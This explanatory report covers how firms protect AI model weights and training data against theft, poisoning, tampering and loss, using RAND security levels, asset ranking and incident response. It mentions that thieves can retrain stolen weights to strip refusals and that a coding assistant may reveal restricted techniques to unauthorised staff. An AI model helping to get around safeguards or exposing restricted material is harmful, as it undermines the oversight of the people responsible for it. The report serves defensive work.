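# Planning for the theft or compromise of a company's most valuable digital assets, including AI models and training data

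## What can be compromised, and why firms plan for it in advance

Planning for the theft or compromise of digital assets means deciding in advance which files and systems a company would be most harmed by losing, and what it will do if an intruder reaches them. Those files used to be things like customer databases, source code and product designs. Companies that train or adapt artificial intelligence (AI) models now also have to consider the models and the data that went into them.

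Security specialists often call a company's most valuable digital assets its crown jewels. *Crown Jewels Analysis*, a method that the American non-profit MITRE has long used with government clients, starts from an organisation's mission and works down to the computer systems and data that the mission most depends on. The definition in *Secure High Value Assets (HVAs)*, a leaflet from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, covers corrupted information and loss of access to a system as well as lost information. A crown-jewel asset is therefore one whose theft, alteration or loss would do the firm severe and lasting harm, and a plan that covers only theft leaves out much of what can go wrong with an AI model.

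### Weights, checkpoints and training data

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter program that uses them. The developer produces the weights through training, which means repeatedly running examples through the model, measuring how far its output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav, who co-wrote a study on protecting weights for the research organisation RAND, write in SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* that a model can have from tens of millions of weights to trillions. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes (GB). Someone with that file and the code to run it has a complete copy of the model.

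A training run can last weeks, so developers save copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, so that a crash does not erase all their progress. A checkpoint often includes other data needed to resume training, but a thief would want it for the weights, and a late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model. Developers then copy the finished weights to inference servers, the computers that run the model to answer users' requests. As a result, a firm probably has copies of its model in many places.

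Training data is whatever the model learned from: web pages, licensed archives, a company's own customer records.

### Five kinds of compromise

The simplest case is theft of the file that contains a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that copies spread quickly by torrent, a system in which users send pieces of a file directly to one another.

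An outsider can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its file. In distillation, someone sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Three US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

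Theft or exposure of training data can do further harm by publicly revealing where the data came from. A hacker who broke into Suno, an AI music company, exposed its source code and customer data. The breach also revealed that Suno had scraped millions of copyrighted songs and lyrics to train its model, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026).

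Some intruders want to alter a company's assets rather than steal them. Poisoning means altering training data so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Editing the weights directly can have a similar effect without retraining. SecurityWeek gives the example of a factory where tampered weights disrupt production, and adds that people tend to believe a computer's answers, right or wrong. Bad output can therefore go unchallenged for some time.

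Destruction is a less subtle form of attack. Its commercial form is ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers who use ransomware to block a victim's systems and also copy files from them. One intrusion can therefore both lock the victim out and steal its data. For the owner of a model, the worst loss of this kind is the last good checkpoint, because replacing it requires another training run.

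### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., RAND, 2024) singles out weights because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The weights hold the results of all the spending on data, computing and research. A thief who has them needs only computers to run them on and the architecture, meaning the layout of the model's calculations, which RAND thinks a thief might infer from the weights themselves.

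A weight file is small relative to what it cost to produce, but it can still be large. RAND had in mind models that fill terabytes, and it counts their size as an advantage for the defender, because a very large transfer is easier to notice or stop. A 140 GB file offers much less of that protection because it fits on a cheap portable drive. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that the techniques behind a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. They judge some of these techniques strategically more valuable than any single model, because they carry over to the next one. But a thief still needs data, computing power and engineers to build something with a technique, whereas a weight file can be used immediately.

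Copying a digital asset leaves the original in place, so the owner's service keeps running and no file is missing. Nevo and Lahav warn that a skilled intruder can copy a model's weights and leave without altering anything, so the owner may never find out.

Even an owner who discovers that its model weights were stolen has no good way to respond. A firm can disable a leaked password by changing it, because a password works only while a server accepts it. Stolen weights run on any suitable machine without contacting the owner, and changing the original does not affect the copy. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that after the LLaMA leak, users posted the model on public sites and Meta filed takedown requests. Such requests can get a file removed from a website with a legal department, but not from a stranger's disk. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models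 of its day leaked irreversibly, and it cites the LLaMA leak in support.

Stealing a model's weights also lets the thief avoid the owner's safeguards. A company that runs its own model can log requests, filter answers and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but these controls run on the company's servers. A thief can run the weights elsewhere, unobserved, and train them further to remove the refusals the developer built in. The stolen copy does not receive the owner's later improvements, which limits the damage if the firm is worried about competitors but helps very little if the danger lies in what the model can already do.

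### What the weights keep of the data

Deleting the training data does not delete what the model learned from it. Yuri Kramarz, an incident responder at the networking company Cisco, notes that language models can reproduce passages of their training text word for word, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. Larger models memorise more, as do models trained repeatedly on the same text. Engineers cannot find and erase a single record in the weights as they could in a database. Methods for making a model forget selected material are immature, Kramarz writes, and most need a full retraining to work reliably. Cisco sells products for this problem, which is a reason to discount its urgent tone, but memorisation is well established in research.

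Stolen weights may also leak personal data, because a model can memorise some of the data it was trained on. The thief can query a private copy as often as they like, unmonitored, to try to extract it. After an ordinary database theft, investigators can often identify which tables were copied and who was listed in them, but no query makes a model list everything it has memorised. Models mostly learn general patterns, so the exposure is usually much smaller than if the training data itself had been stolen, but the firm cannot say how much smaller.

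### Frontier developers and everyone else

A frontier developer is a company whose models match or exceed the most capable in existence. Its model weights are obviously its most valuable digital asset. Much of its training data may come from public web pages or commercial suppliers, where others could get it too. Beyond these firms' commercial interests, RAND worries that future models might be dangerous enough in the wrong hands to affect national security, and that the likely thieves include states.

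For an ordinary firm the order is often reversed. If it runs a public model unchanged, the weights are no secret, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of them, though the firm still needs to know that nobody has tampered with the copy it uses. Its own data, and whatever any model has learned from that data, are what other firms lack. SecurityWeek gives the example of a model that detects financial fraud. A criminal who steals it has little interest in its general abilities and wants to learn how it spots fraud in order to evade it.

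A hypothetical firm with 1,200 staff has adapted a model with 70 billion parameters, also called weights, using 4 terabytes (TB) of licensed and customer data. It runs the model on inference servers in three regions, so it must keep copies of the weights in at least three places. The weights take up 140 GB, 3.5% as much space as the data. A thief short of time might well take the weights, but the firm's customers and licensors would probably be angrier if the data were stolen.

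### Assuming that somebody will get in

Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to assume that another incident will happen, even if they can't predict when. When NIST issued the previous version of their guide in 2012, incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a team could usually deal with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. AI companies are affected too. Hugging Face, which runs a popular platform for sharing models, reported an incident in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to how capable an attacker a system can probably resist. It concluded in 2024 that no developer could yet protect an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers.

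A firm that plans for compromise assumes that somebody will get into some part of its network, perhaps through a laptop or a supplier's account, but not that its model weights will be stolen. Nearly everything the firm can still influence happens between the break-in and the theft, including how many machines an intruder can reach from the first one, how quickly data can leave, and how soon a person looks at the alert. The firm therefore moves part of its budget from keeping people out to limiting what they can reach. Managers also settle difficult questions beforehand, such as who may shut down the inference servers in every region in the middle of the night, knowing what the outage will cost.

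Prevention still matters. Nelson and colleagues observe that having fewer incidents frees responders to handle the serious ones, and that good protection slows an intruder's movement between machines. Prevention matters even more for model weights, because nothing a firm does after a theft can bring them back. Published guidance says less about what to do after a theft. RAND's 2024 study, for example, describes planning for the resulting harm as important but outside its scope.

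### The response cycle

Incident response customarily follows six steps: prepare, detect, contain, eradicate, recover and learn. NIST's 2012 guide described the work as a cycle of four phases, in which a specialist team handled the incident, reviewed it and went back to preparing. Revision 3 of the guide, Special Publication 800-61, published in April 2025, groups the same work under the six "Functions" of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general scheme for managing security risk. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation and continue whether or not there is an incident. Detect, Respond and Recover make up the response.

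To prepare, the hypothetical firm lists every place where it stores its weights, checkpoints and training data, and who is responsible for each. It records who has the authority to disconnect a system, keeps logs, and makes backups, which it tests by restoring them.

Detection begins with unusual activity, most of it harmless. Suppose an inference server that normally sends short answers starts sending a long, steady stream of data to an unfamiliar address. An analyst checks this against criteria the firm wrote earlier and declares an incident.

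Containment and eradication both fall under Respond. Containment stops the intruder from doing further damage while the investigation continues. In this case, the firm disconnects the server from the network. Responders sometimes prefer to leave an intruder in place and watch to learn more. Nelson and colleagues say responders should discuss this with the legal department first, and warn that the intruder may use the delay to break into other systems. Eradication removes the intruder's access and closes the way in by deleting malicious software, disabling hijacked accounts and repairing the weakness on every affected machine. If the team checks only the server that triggered the alarm, it may miss an intrusion that continues elsewhere.

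Recovery returns systems, data and models to a state that the firm has reason to trust. To recover a model, the firm needs a known-good copy, meaning a backup or checkpoint that it can show was made before the compromise and has not been altered since. Nelson and colleagues tell firms to check backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them, and think firms may need to replace hardware after an attack by a very sophisticated intruder. Recovery cannot restore secrecy, so if an intruder copied the weights, they will still have the model after the firm's systems are running again.

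The 2012 guide put learning in a review after the incident. The new guide makes it a continuous activity called Improvement, and recommends sharing lessons as soon as someone identifies them. If the invented firm's investigators discover on the second day that an old checkpoint is in a storage folder open to all 1,200 staff, they should have someone look for other such folders that afternoon.

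## Deciding which assets and which attackers to plan for

MITRE advises organisations to find the few systems that matter most, because making every system able to keep working during an attack would cost too much. To do this, a firm lists its assets, traces every copy of each one and everything it depends on, estimates the harm from theft, alteration and loss separately, and ranks the assets by those estimates. It can then decide which attackers to plan for, since a file that interests a foreign intelligence service may be of no use to a blackmailer.

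### Finding the assets and what they depend on

Crown Jewels Analysis identifies a firm's most important assets by working down from its mission. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes four layers: the organisation's objectives, the tasks that achieve them, the system functions those tasks need, and the assets that provide the functions. This method avoids a weakness of searching the firm's storage for anything large or secret, which would find the model weights but could miss small files on which everything else depends.

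One of the hypothetical firm's objectives is to answer customers' requests in three regions. This requires someone to keep the right version of the model running, and each inference server to check that a model file is genuine before loading it. The check depends on a signing key, a short secret number that the firm uses to mark its own files.

Staff then score each link between layers by how badly the upper item would be affected if the lower one failed. The scale has four steps: total failure, significant degradation, a partial loss that a workaround can cover, and little or no effect. Software can simulate the failure of one or more assets and trace the consequences upwards. In one example from Kertzner and colleagues, the gateway between a power company's office network and its industrial equipment fails. Operators can no longer monitor electricity distribution, which could make the supply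 less safe.

Often no single person in an organisation knows all these links, so the method relies on interviews with everyone from business owners to technicians. At an AI company, the person who runs the nightly backups may know of copies that the head of research doesn't.

Kertzner and colleagues wrote for industrial plants, and their method is to consider what happens when an asset fails or misbehaves. This works for assets that are lost or altered, but a thief who copies a model's weights causes no failure, so a firm that followed the method literally could rate the theft as harmless.

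The US government's approach addresses this gap. *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies* (Mulvaney, 2018), a memorandum from the White House budget office, lets an agency designate information or a system as a "high value asset" if it meets any of three criteria. The first is that the agency cannot perform its essential functions on time without the asset, the second is that the asset is critical to the security of the civilian government as a whole, and the third is that it is of high value to the government or its adversaries. Under the third, an agency must consider what a file is worth to somebody else. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps the first and third criteria in its advice to other organisations.

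CISA also says that a system that a high value asset depends on may itself be a high value asset, and that the firm should protect both at the same level. Its example is Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and logins. Applied strictly, this rule makes the list very long, because almost everything in a company depends on the login system, which has dependencies of its own. MITRE's scores help keep the list short because they distinguish dependencies whose failure would stop the business from those with a workaround.

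Ordinary firms could usefully copy another federal rule. When an agency decides not to fix a weakness in a high value asset, Mulvaney requires the head of the agency to sign a letter explaining why. A chief executive who has to sign such a letter will probably ask what the fix would cost.

The firm then traces the copies of each asset. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. The firm can use these as a checklist, but should add backups and suppliers. For each copy, it records who can read it, who can change it, and which system grants them access.

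### Rating the harm

The hypothetical firm has six assets to rate: its weights, training data, training code, signing keys, evaluation sets and optimizer state. Evaluation sets are the questions and reference answers the firm uses to test each new version. Optimizer state is the running record a training program uses to decide how to adjust each weight. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages per weight. At 32 bits each, those averages take up 560 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, four times as much as the weights.

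The table numbers MITRE's four levels of harm from 4, for harm that would stop the business or do it lasting damage, to 1, for little or no harm. The firm ranks each asset by its highest score and breaks ties by total score. The firm and its scores are invented.

| Rank | Asset | Theft | Alteration | Loss | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training data (4 TB) | 4 | 3 | 2 | Customers and licensors could leave or sue; poisoned records would affect the next model |
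| 2 | Signing keys | 4 | 2 | 2 | A thief could make altered weights pass as genuine in every region |
| 3 | Weights (140 GB) | 3 | 3 | 2 | A rival could run the model; tampered weights would give customers bad answers |
| 4 | Training code | 2 | 3 | 1 | A hidden change could affect every future model, but developers hold many copies |
| 5 | Evaluation sets | 2 | 2 | 2 | The firm could no longer trust its test results or compare versions |
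| 6 | Optimizer state (560 GB) | 1 | 2 | 2 | Only someone resuming the same training run needs it |

A single score per asset would hide the fact that training code matters mainly because someone could alter it, while signing keys matter mainly because someone could steal them. Some scores also depend on the firm's existing preparations. Alteration of the weights rates 3 rather than 4 only because the firm can recover from a known-good copy. A frontier developer would fill in the table differently, and would almost certainly give theft of its weights a 4.

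### Copies that nobody remembers

The table is based on the assumption that every copy is as well guarded as the best one, which is rarely true. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works on protecting AI developers from states, said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops. RAND lists less secure extra copies as a separate route to theft. A thief who finds such a copy can avoid the rest of the firm's security, however good it is.

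The firm can give each asset a second score, from 1 to 3, for how easily somebody could reach its most exposed copy. Suppose all six assets start with a second score of 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 4 each for the training data and the keys and 3 for the weights, so the order stays the same. Then someone discovers that an engineer copied a checkpoint to a laptop last spring. The second score for the weights rises to 3, which brings their total to 9 and moves them to the top.

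A week later the firm learns that a contractor who labels its data left a large sample of customer records in a cloud storage folder that anyone with the link can open. The training data now scores 12. Multiplying rough scores like these doesn't strictly measure risk, but the firm can still use the ranking to see that its two most urgent jobs are deleting a file from a laptop and a folder at a contractor. Both cost far less than a new security system.

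The same search can change the ratings for alteration and loss. If all three regions load their weights from one master file, a change to that file reaches every customer, so the regional copies offer less safety than they seemed to.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 attack vectors, or ways to steal a model's weights. The vectors fall into nine categories and include unpatched software, stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and, in the extreme case, armed break-ins. The vast majority have occurred in practice. For each vector, the experts estimated how likely attackers with different levels of resources would be to succeed against an average technology company. Eight of the vectors are realistic only for states.

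RAND sorts attackers into classes by operational capacity (OC), defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5.

| Class | Rough resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Level meant to withstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | SL2 |
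| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but existing access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's help | Leading intelligence agencies on standard operations | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The most capable states on their highest priorities | SL5 |

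The attacker's budget rises a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, so a firm that moves from SL2 to SL3 is preparing for a very different opponent. RAND also defines the top level more cautiously, saying that an SL3 system can "likely" stop its class of attacker but only that someone could plausibly claim an SL5 system stops its own.

The levels give managers and security staff a common way to describe a goal. A board can discuss a goal such as withstanding a criminal group but not an intelligence agency, and RAND lists protective measures for each level, so the security team can see what the goal would involve. RAND warns that extra spending against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another, and the lists can help a firm find such gaps. For example, a firm with excellent software security but an unlocked server room would find the gap by reading the SL2 list. RAND presents the lists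 as information for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

### Objections to the scale

Ranking attackers on a single scale leaves out many differences between them. RAND acknowledges that its scale combines funding, expertise, staff numbers and existing access into one number. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes describing attackers by six attributes instead. STIX, an established format for sharing threat information, already separates an attacker's type and role from their sophistication.

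The simplification causes the most trouble with insiders. An engineer leaving for a competitor may have no hacking skills and almost no budget, but is in OC3 with world-famous criminal gangs. RAND groups them because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. As a result, a firm that stops at SL2 has not planned for attacks by its own staff, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

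The scale also covers only theft. RAND's study excluded poisoned training data, altered weights and destroyed checkpoints, so reaching SL3 is little evidence that the training code and optimizer state are protected, as both score worse in the asset table for alteration than for theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top level, adds protection against alteration and loss of access.

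A company's claim to have reached a security level is also hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise of security "at a level generally aligned with RAND SL 2" as vague. The developer explains that it has adopted RAND's goals and principles but not the specific measures. Two companies that both claim SL2 could therefore have few security measures in common.

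RAND's classes date from 2024, and AI has since changed what an attacker can do on a small budget. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial, completed in January 2026, in which 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers. The benefit was too small to be statistically significant. But Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI available by April 2026 had put offensive skills within reach of far more people, including those with no expertise. A firm should therefore treat the lower rows of the table as minimums, because one person with $1,000 may now be able to do what used to take a professional several weeks.

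Experts disagree most sharply about the top of the scale. Some of those RAND interviewed thought that its measures for SL3 would stop anyone, while others said that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. One argument for the second view is that a model in use has to sit in the memory of computers that people build, deliver and repair, and an attacker with a thousand specialists and several years needs only one of those people or machines to fail.

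*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, states that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against the most determined states, and that building such sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to adopt SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Their draft puts the model on a network with no outside connections, which suits a laboratory that uses its model for internal research but not a company that sells access to its model over the internet. They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

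A firm should probably plan on the assumption that a top-priority state operation would succeed. Strong protection can still be worthwhile. By RAND's definitions, the leading states can each run more than a hundred ordinary operations (OC4) a year but only a handful of top-priority ones (OC5). If a model is safe from OC4 operations, a state would have to use one of its few OC5 operations to steal it, so it would have to want the model more than nearly all its other targets.

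### Know-how in heads, chats and code

The asset table leaves out the methods a firm used to build its model because no single file contains them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such progress is very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language model performance about every eight months.

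Securing the code for a training method doesn't protect the description of it in the company's internal documentation or stop the researchers who know it from sharing it. Unlike 140 GB of weights, some of the most important ideas in the field fit into a few sentences, and experts at RAND's workshop said that one could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Many people also need to know a technique in order to use it, whereas most staff who work with a model never need the weight file.

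Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories. They took 38 from the earlier study and added six, including former employees, people reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and questions designed to draw information out of staff. The experts worried most about human sources, especially employees who give things away by accident at conferences or in conversation. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase may also show a restricted technique to a colleague who isn't supposed to see it.

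The report defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. Its central measure is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2, sensitive research is informally shared only with the teams that need it. By level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. A firm can choose different levels for its weights and its techniques, such as 4 for the weights and 2 for the techniques. Protecting the techniques still requires some protection for the weights, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.

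These findings rest largely on the judgement of 20 experts, and they concern how feasible each kind of theft is, not how much harm it would do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make clear that each organisation has to decide for itself which insights deserve protection. A good test is how long an insight will remain an advantage. Some techniques help for only a few weeks before a rival discovers them independently, so there is little point in keeping them secret for years. The hypothetical firm, which adapted its model largely with published methods, would probably rank its know-how well below its customers' data. The exception might be its notes on how it cleaned and selected that data, which a competitor could use at once.

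### Choosing a level below the frontier

A firm can choose a security level for each important asset by asking who would want it and what they would spend to get it. Google DeepMind's safety policy uses similar reasoning to set SL2 for models that could help someone make certain weapons of mass destruction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the explanation that the people who would gain most from such help have low to medium resources and probably couldn't mount an OC3 theft. Nevo objects that SL2 would not keep out criminal syndicates or insiders.

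Nevo's objection is strong because the thief and the eventual user may be different people. A criminal group with no interest in weapons could steal the model file and sell it, or post it online for anyone to download, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. An ordinary firm should likewise consider where its data could end up, as well as who might take it.

The hypothetical firm's most likely opponents are extortionists who want its customers' records, a competitor, and a departing employee. All of them can fall into OC3. A sensible goal would be SL2 across the whole company, then SL3 for the training data, signing keys and weights. RAND generally recommends completing one level before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply and a half-finished higher level leaves simple attack routes open. SL4 would make sense only if the firm had reason to expect an attack by a state. For example, if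 the training data included documents from a customer that is a defence contractor, they could attract an intelligence agency that has no interest in the firm itself.

Nevo points out that companies bear only part of the harm when someone compromises their AI systems, so they tend to spend too little on security. A company should therefore include its customers' losses when it rates harm, even losses it would not be liable for.

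Too much protection burdens staff and makes hiring harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect their first two security levels to add little to a company's daily work and the third to slow people down noticeably. At level 4, staff would face strict rules on foreign travel, have to report certain relationships, and work remotely only from approved locations. Level 5 rules out remote work on the protected techniques and includes living quarters on site. A firm with 1,200 staff and a good fraud-detection model would struggle to hire on those terms. RAND's experts disagreed about some measures, such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Those from intelligence agencies mostly considered the rooms essential against states, while some from commercial cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

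Excessive restrictions can also defeat their purpose. A researcher who has to wait two days for permission to open a checkpoint will be tempted to keep a private copy next time, and that copy may be much easier to steal than the original. If the firm spends its budget on guarding the weights against spies, it may also have no money left to test its backups.

CISA suggests prioritising inspections in the same way. An organisation might hire outsiders to assess the top half of its list and have its own staff assess the rest. Every system would be assessed at least once every three years, and weaknesses would be fixed within 30 days where possible. For the hypothetical firm, outsiders would examine the training data, the signing keys and the weights. Three years is too long for an AI company, which may replace its model several times in that time. It would do better to review the ranking whenever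 it trains a new model or sends data to a new supplier, since either event creates copies that the old list doesn't include.

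## Protecting weights so that one break-in does not yield them

An intruder who takes over one laptop should still face several obstacles before reaching the model weights. A firm can add these obstacles in order of cost, starting with measures that need no new technology. The first is deleting spare copies of the weights, because every later control has to cover each copy that remains.

### Fewer copies in fewer places

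The firm keeps one master copy of its weights in a closely guarded store, lets its inference servers load from there, and deletes any other copies. RAND's checklist of controls for model weights includes a central inventory of the models in service and storage on secure servers, not local devices. The firm can also delete checkpoints automatically after, say, 90 days unless someone asks to keep them.

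Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of reaching any given copy of the weights, independently of the others. With 40 copies, the chance that the thief reaches at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With six copies, it is about 6%. In practice, copies often share a login system, so one stolen administrator password may give access to all of them. Deleting copies then reduces the risk less than it would if the copies were independent.

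When a firm deletes extra copies of its model weights, researchers can no longer keep a checkpoint on their own machines, and they sometimes lose an old version they wanted to compare. The control fails when somebody makes a new copy to save time, so the firm has to repeat its search for copies.

Having fewer copies also makes a model easier to destroy, so the firm needs at least one backup. A backup protects against loss but gives a thief another copy to steal, so RAND's checklist is misleading when it describes regular backups as a way to prevent theft. The firm should guard each backup as carefully as the master copy.

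### Few people, and two to approve

Under the strictest form of this control, nobody has permanent access to the weight file. An engineer who needs it gives a reason and confirms their identity with a physical security key. A colleague approves the request, and the permission expires after a few hours. In October 2024, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a similar scheme in a list of security plans. It called the plans non-binding but said many of the measures were already in place.

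Two-person approval stops an employee acting alone or a thief who has only one employee's password. But an engineer who can change the program that loads the weights could make it copy them elsewhere without asking for access, so Anthropic's plan also requires a second person to review changes to that code.

For the most important operations, a firm can enforce a two-person rule mathematically by splitting the key that unlocks the weights. It generates a random string A, as long as the key K, and combines the two bit by bit with XOR to get B = K ⊕ A. One employee holds A and another holds B. Neither string alone reveals anything about the key, but A ⊕ B gives back K. A related method, Shamir's secret sharing, can split the key into three shares, any two of which recover it, so the firm can still unlock the weights when one holder is away.

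This control makes researchers wait for approval. It fails if colleagues approve every request without reading it, or if an intruder controls the engineer's laptop and waits for a genuine approval. In the control text that Thiergart and colleagues build on, NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. It also warns organisations to consider the risks of requiring two people when safety depends on an immediate response. By the same reasoning, a company should require two people to copy the weights but let one person disconnect a server.

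### Encryption in storage and in transit

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. The key to a 140 GB weight file may be only 32 bytes, so a firm can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them. RAND's checklist recommends encrypting weights in storage and while they move between machines.

Encrypting the weights in storage and in transit protects them against a stolen disk, a lost backup or a tapped cable. Researchers barely notice the encryption, because software decrypts the file automatically. For the same reason, it does little against a thief who has logged in as an authorised user. Firms also defeat their own encryption when they store the key beside the file. A firm that loses every copy of the key loses the model too, so the key needs a backup stored elsewhere.

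### Changing the algorithm on old backups

A backup may sit in storage for ten years, and its encryption has to last as long as the contents need to stay secret. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, and the companies are not publishing their methods.

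The two companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings also do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Still, both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and will switch critical systems sooner.

US agencies responded similarly. The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement the same day that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they too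 advised businesses to move quickly.

Backups are a special case because a thief can copy an encrypted one now and decrypt it later. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information, hoping to decrypt it one day. Re-encrypting the original does not protect a copy that has already been stolen.

A firm typically encrypts a backup with a cipher such as AES, then encrypts the AES key with a public-key algorithm such as RSA. If only the public-key algorithm is weak, the firm can re-encrypt the 32-byte key with a new algorithm and leave the 140 GB file unchanged, provided it destroys the old encrypted copy of the key. If the cipher itself failed, the firm would have to decrypt and re-encrypt every backup.

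Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that officials had named no algorithm by 4 December. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing. In a post that Tsai quotes, he told readers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common public-key methods, needs replacing.

Newer algorithms can also fail. In Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), researchers report using a model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES. Neither result affects systems in use, but both support Otto's view in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that being able to change algorithms matters more than trusting any one of them.

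A firm can prepare by recording, for every backup, which algorithms protect it, where the key is and how long the contents must stay secret. Its backup software should let staff change the algorithm in its settings, and staff should try the change on one backup before they have to make it on all of them. The hypothetical firm should start with its training data, because the customer records in it can embarrass people for decades, while a rival may have no use for today's model in three years.

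### Confidential computing

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the weights when the model runs. To answer a request, a processor multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by the weights, so it needs their unencrypted values. Every inference server therefore holds a readable copy in memory while it runs, and an intruder with full control of the server can read that copy without breaking any encryption.

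Confidential computing narrows this gap. It uses processors with a protected area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, even on an administrator's orders. The weights stay encrypted everywhere else. Before the firm releases the key, it needs proof that it is dealing with such a processor and that the processor is running the right software. The procedure that supplies this proof is called attestation, and typically works like this:

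1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip, where outside software cannot read it, and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the chip starts up, it computes a short fingerprint of each piece of software before running it, and stores the fingerprints.
3. The firm's key server, which controls the key to the weights, sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the fingerprints and the random number with its secret key and returns them.
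5. The key server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match software the firm has approved. It also checks the random number, in case somebody is replaying an old answer.
6. If everything matches, the key server sends the key to the weights in a form that only this chip can open. The chip then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

Keeping the weights in protected memory defends a firm against a dishonest administrator at its cloud provider, and against an intruder who has taken over the host, the ordinary computer that the AI chip is attached to. The firm's engineers can't look into that memory either, so they find faults harder to diagnose. They also have to update the list of approved fingerprints with every new software version.

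Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the chip will still correctly attest that the approved program is running.

The hardware also has limits. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a protected area in the host's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an intruder from combining individually harmless operations into a sequence that moves data out. Ascend-CC, a research design, addresses this by having the chip check the order of its tasks. Alternatively, a developer can merge small operations into a few larger ones and verify that those don't leak data, alone or in combination.

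### Narrow interfaces to the weights

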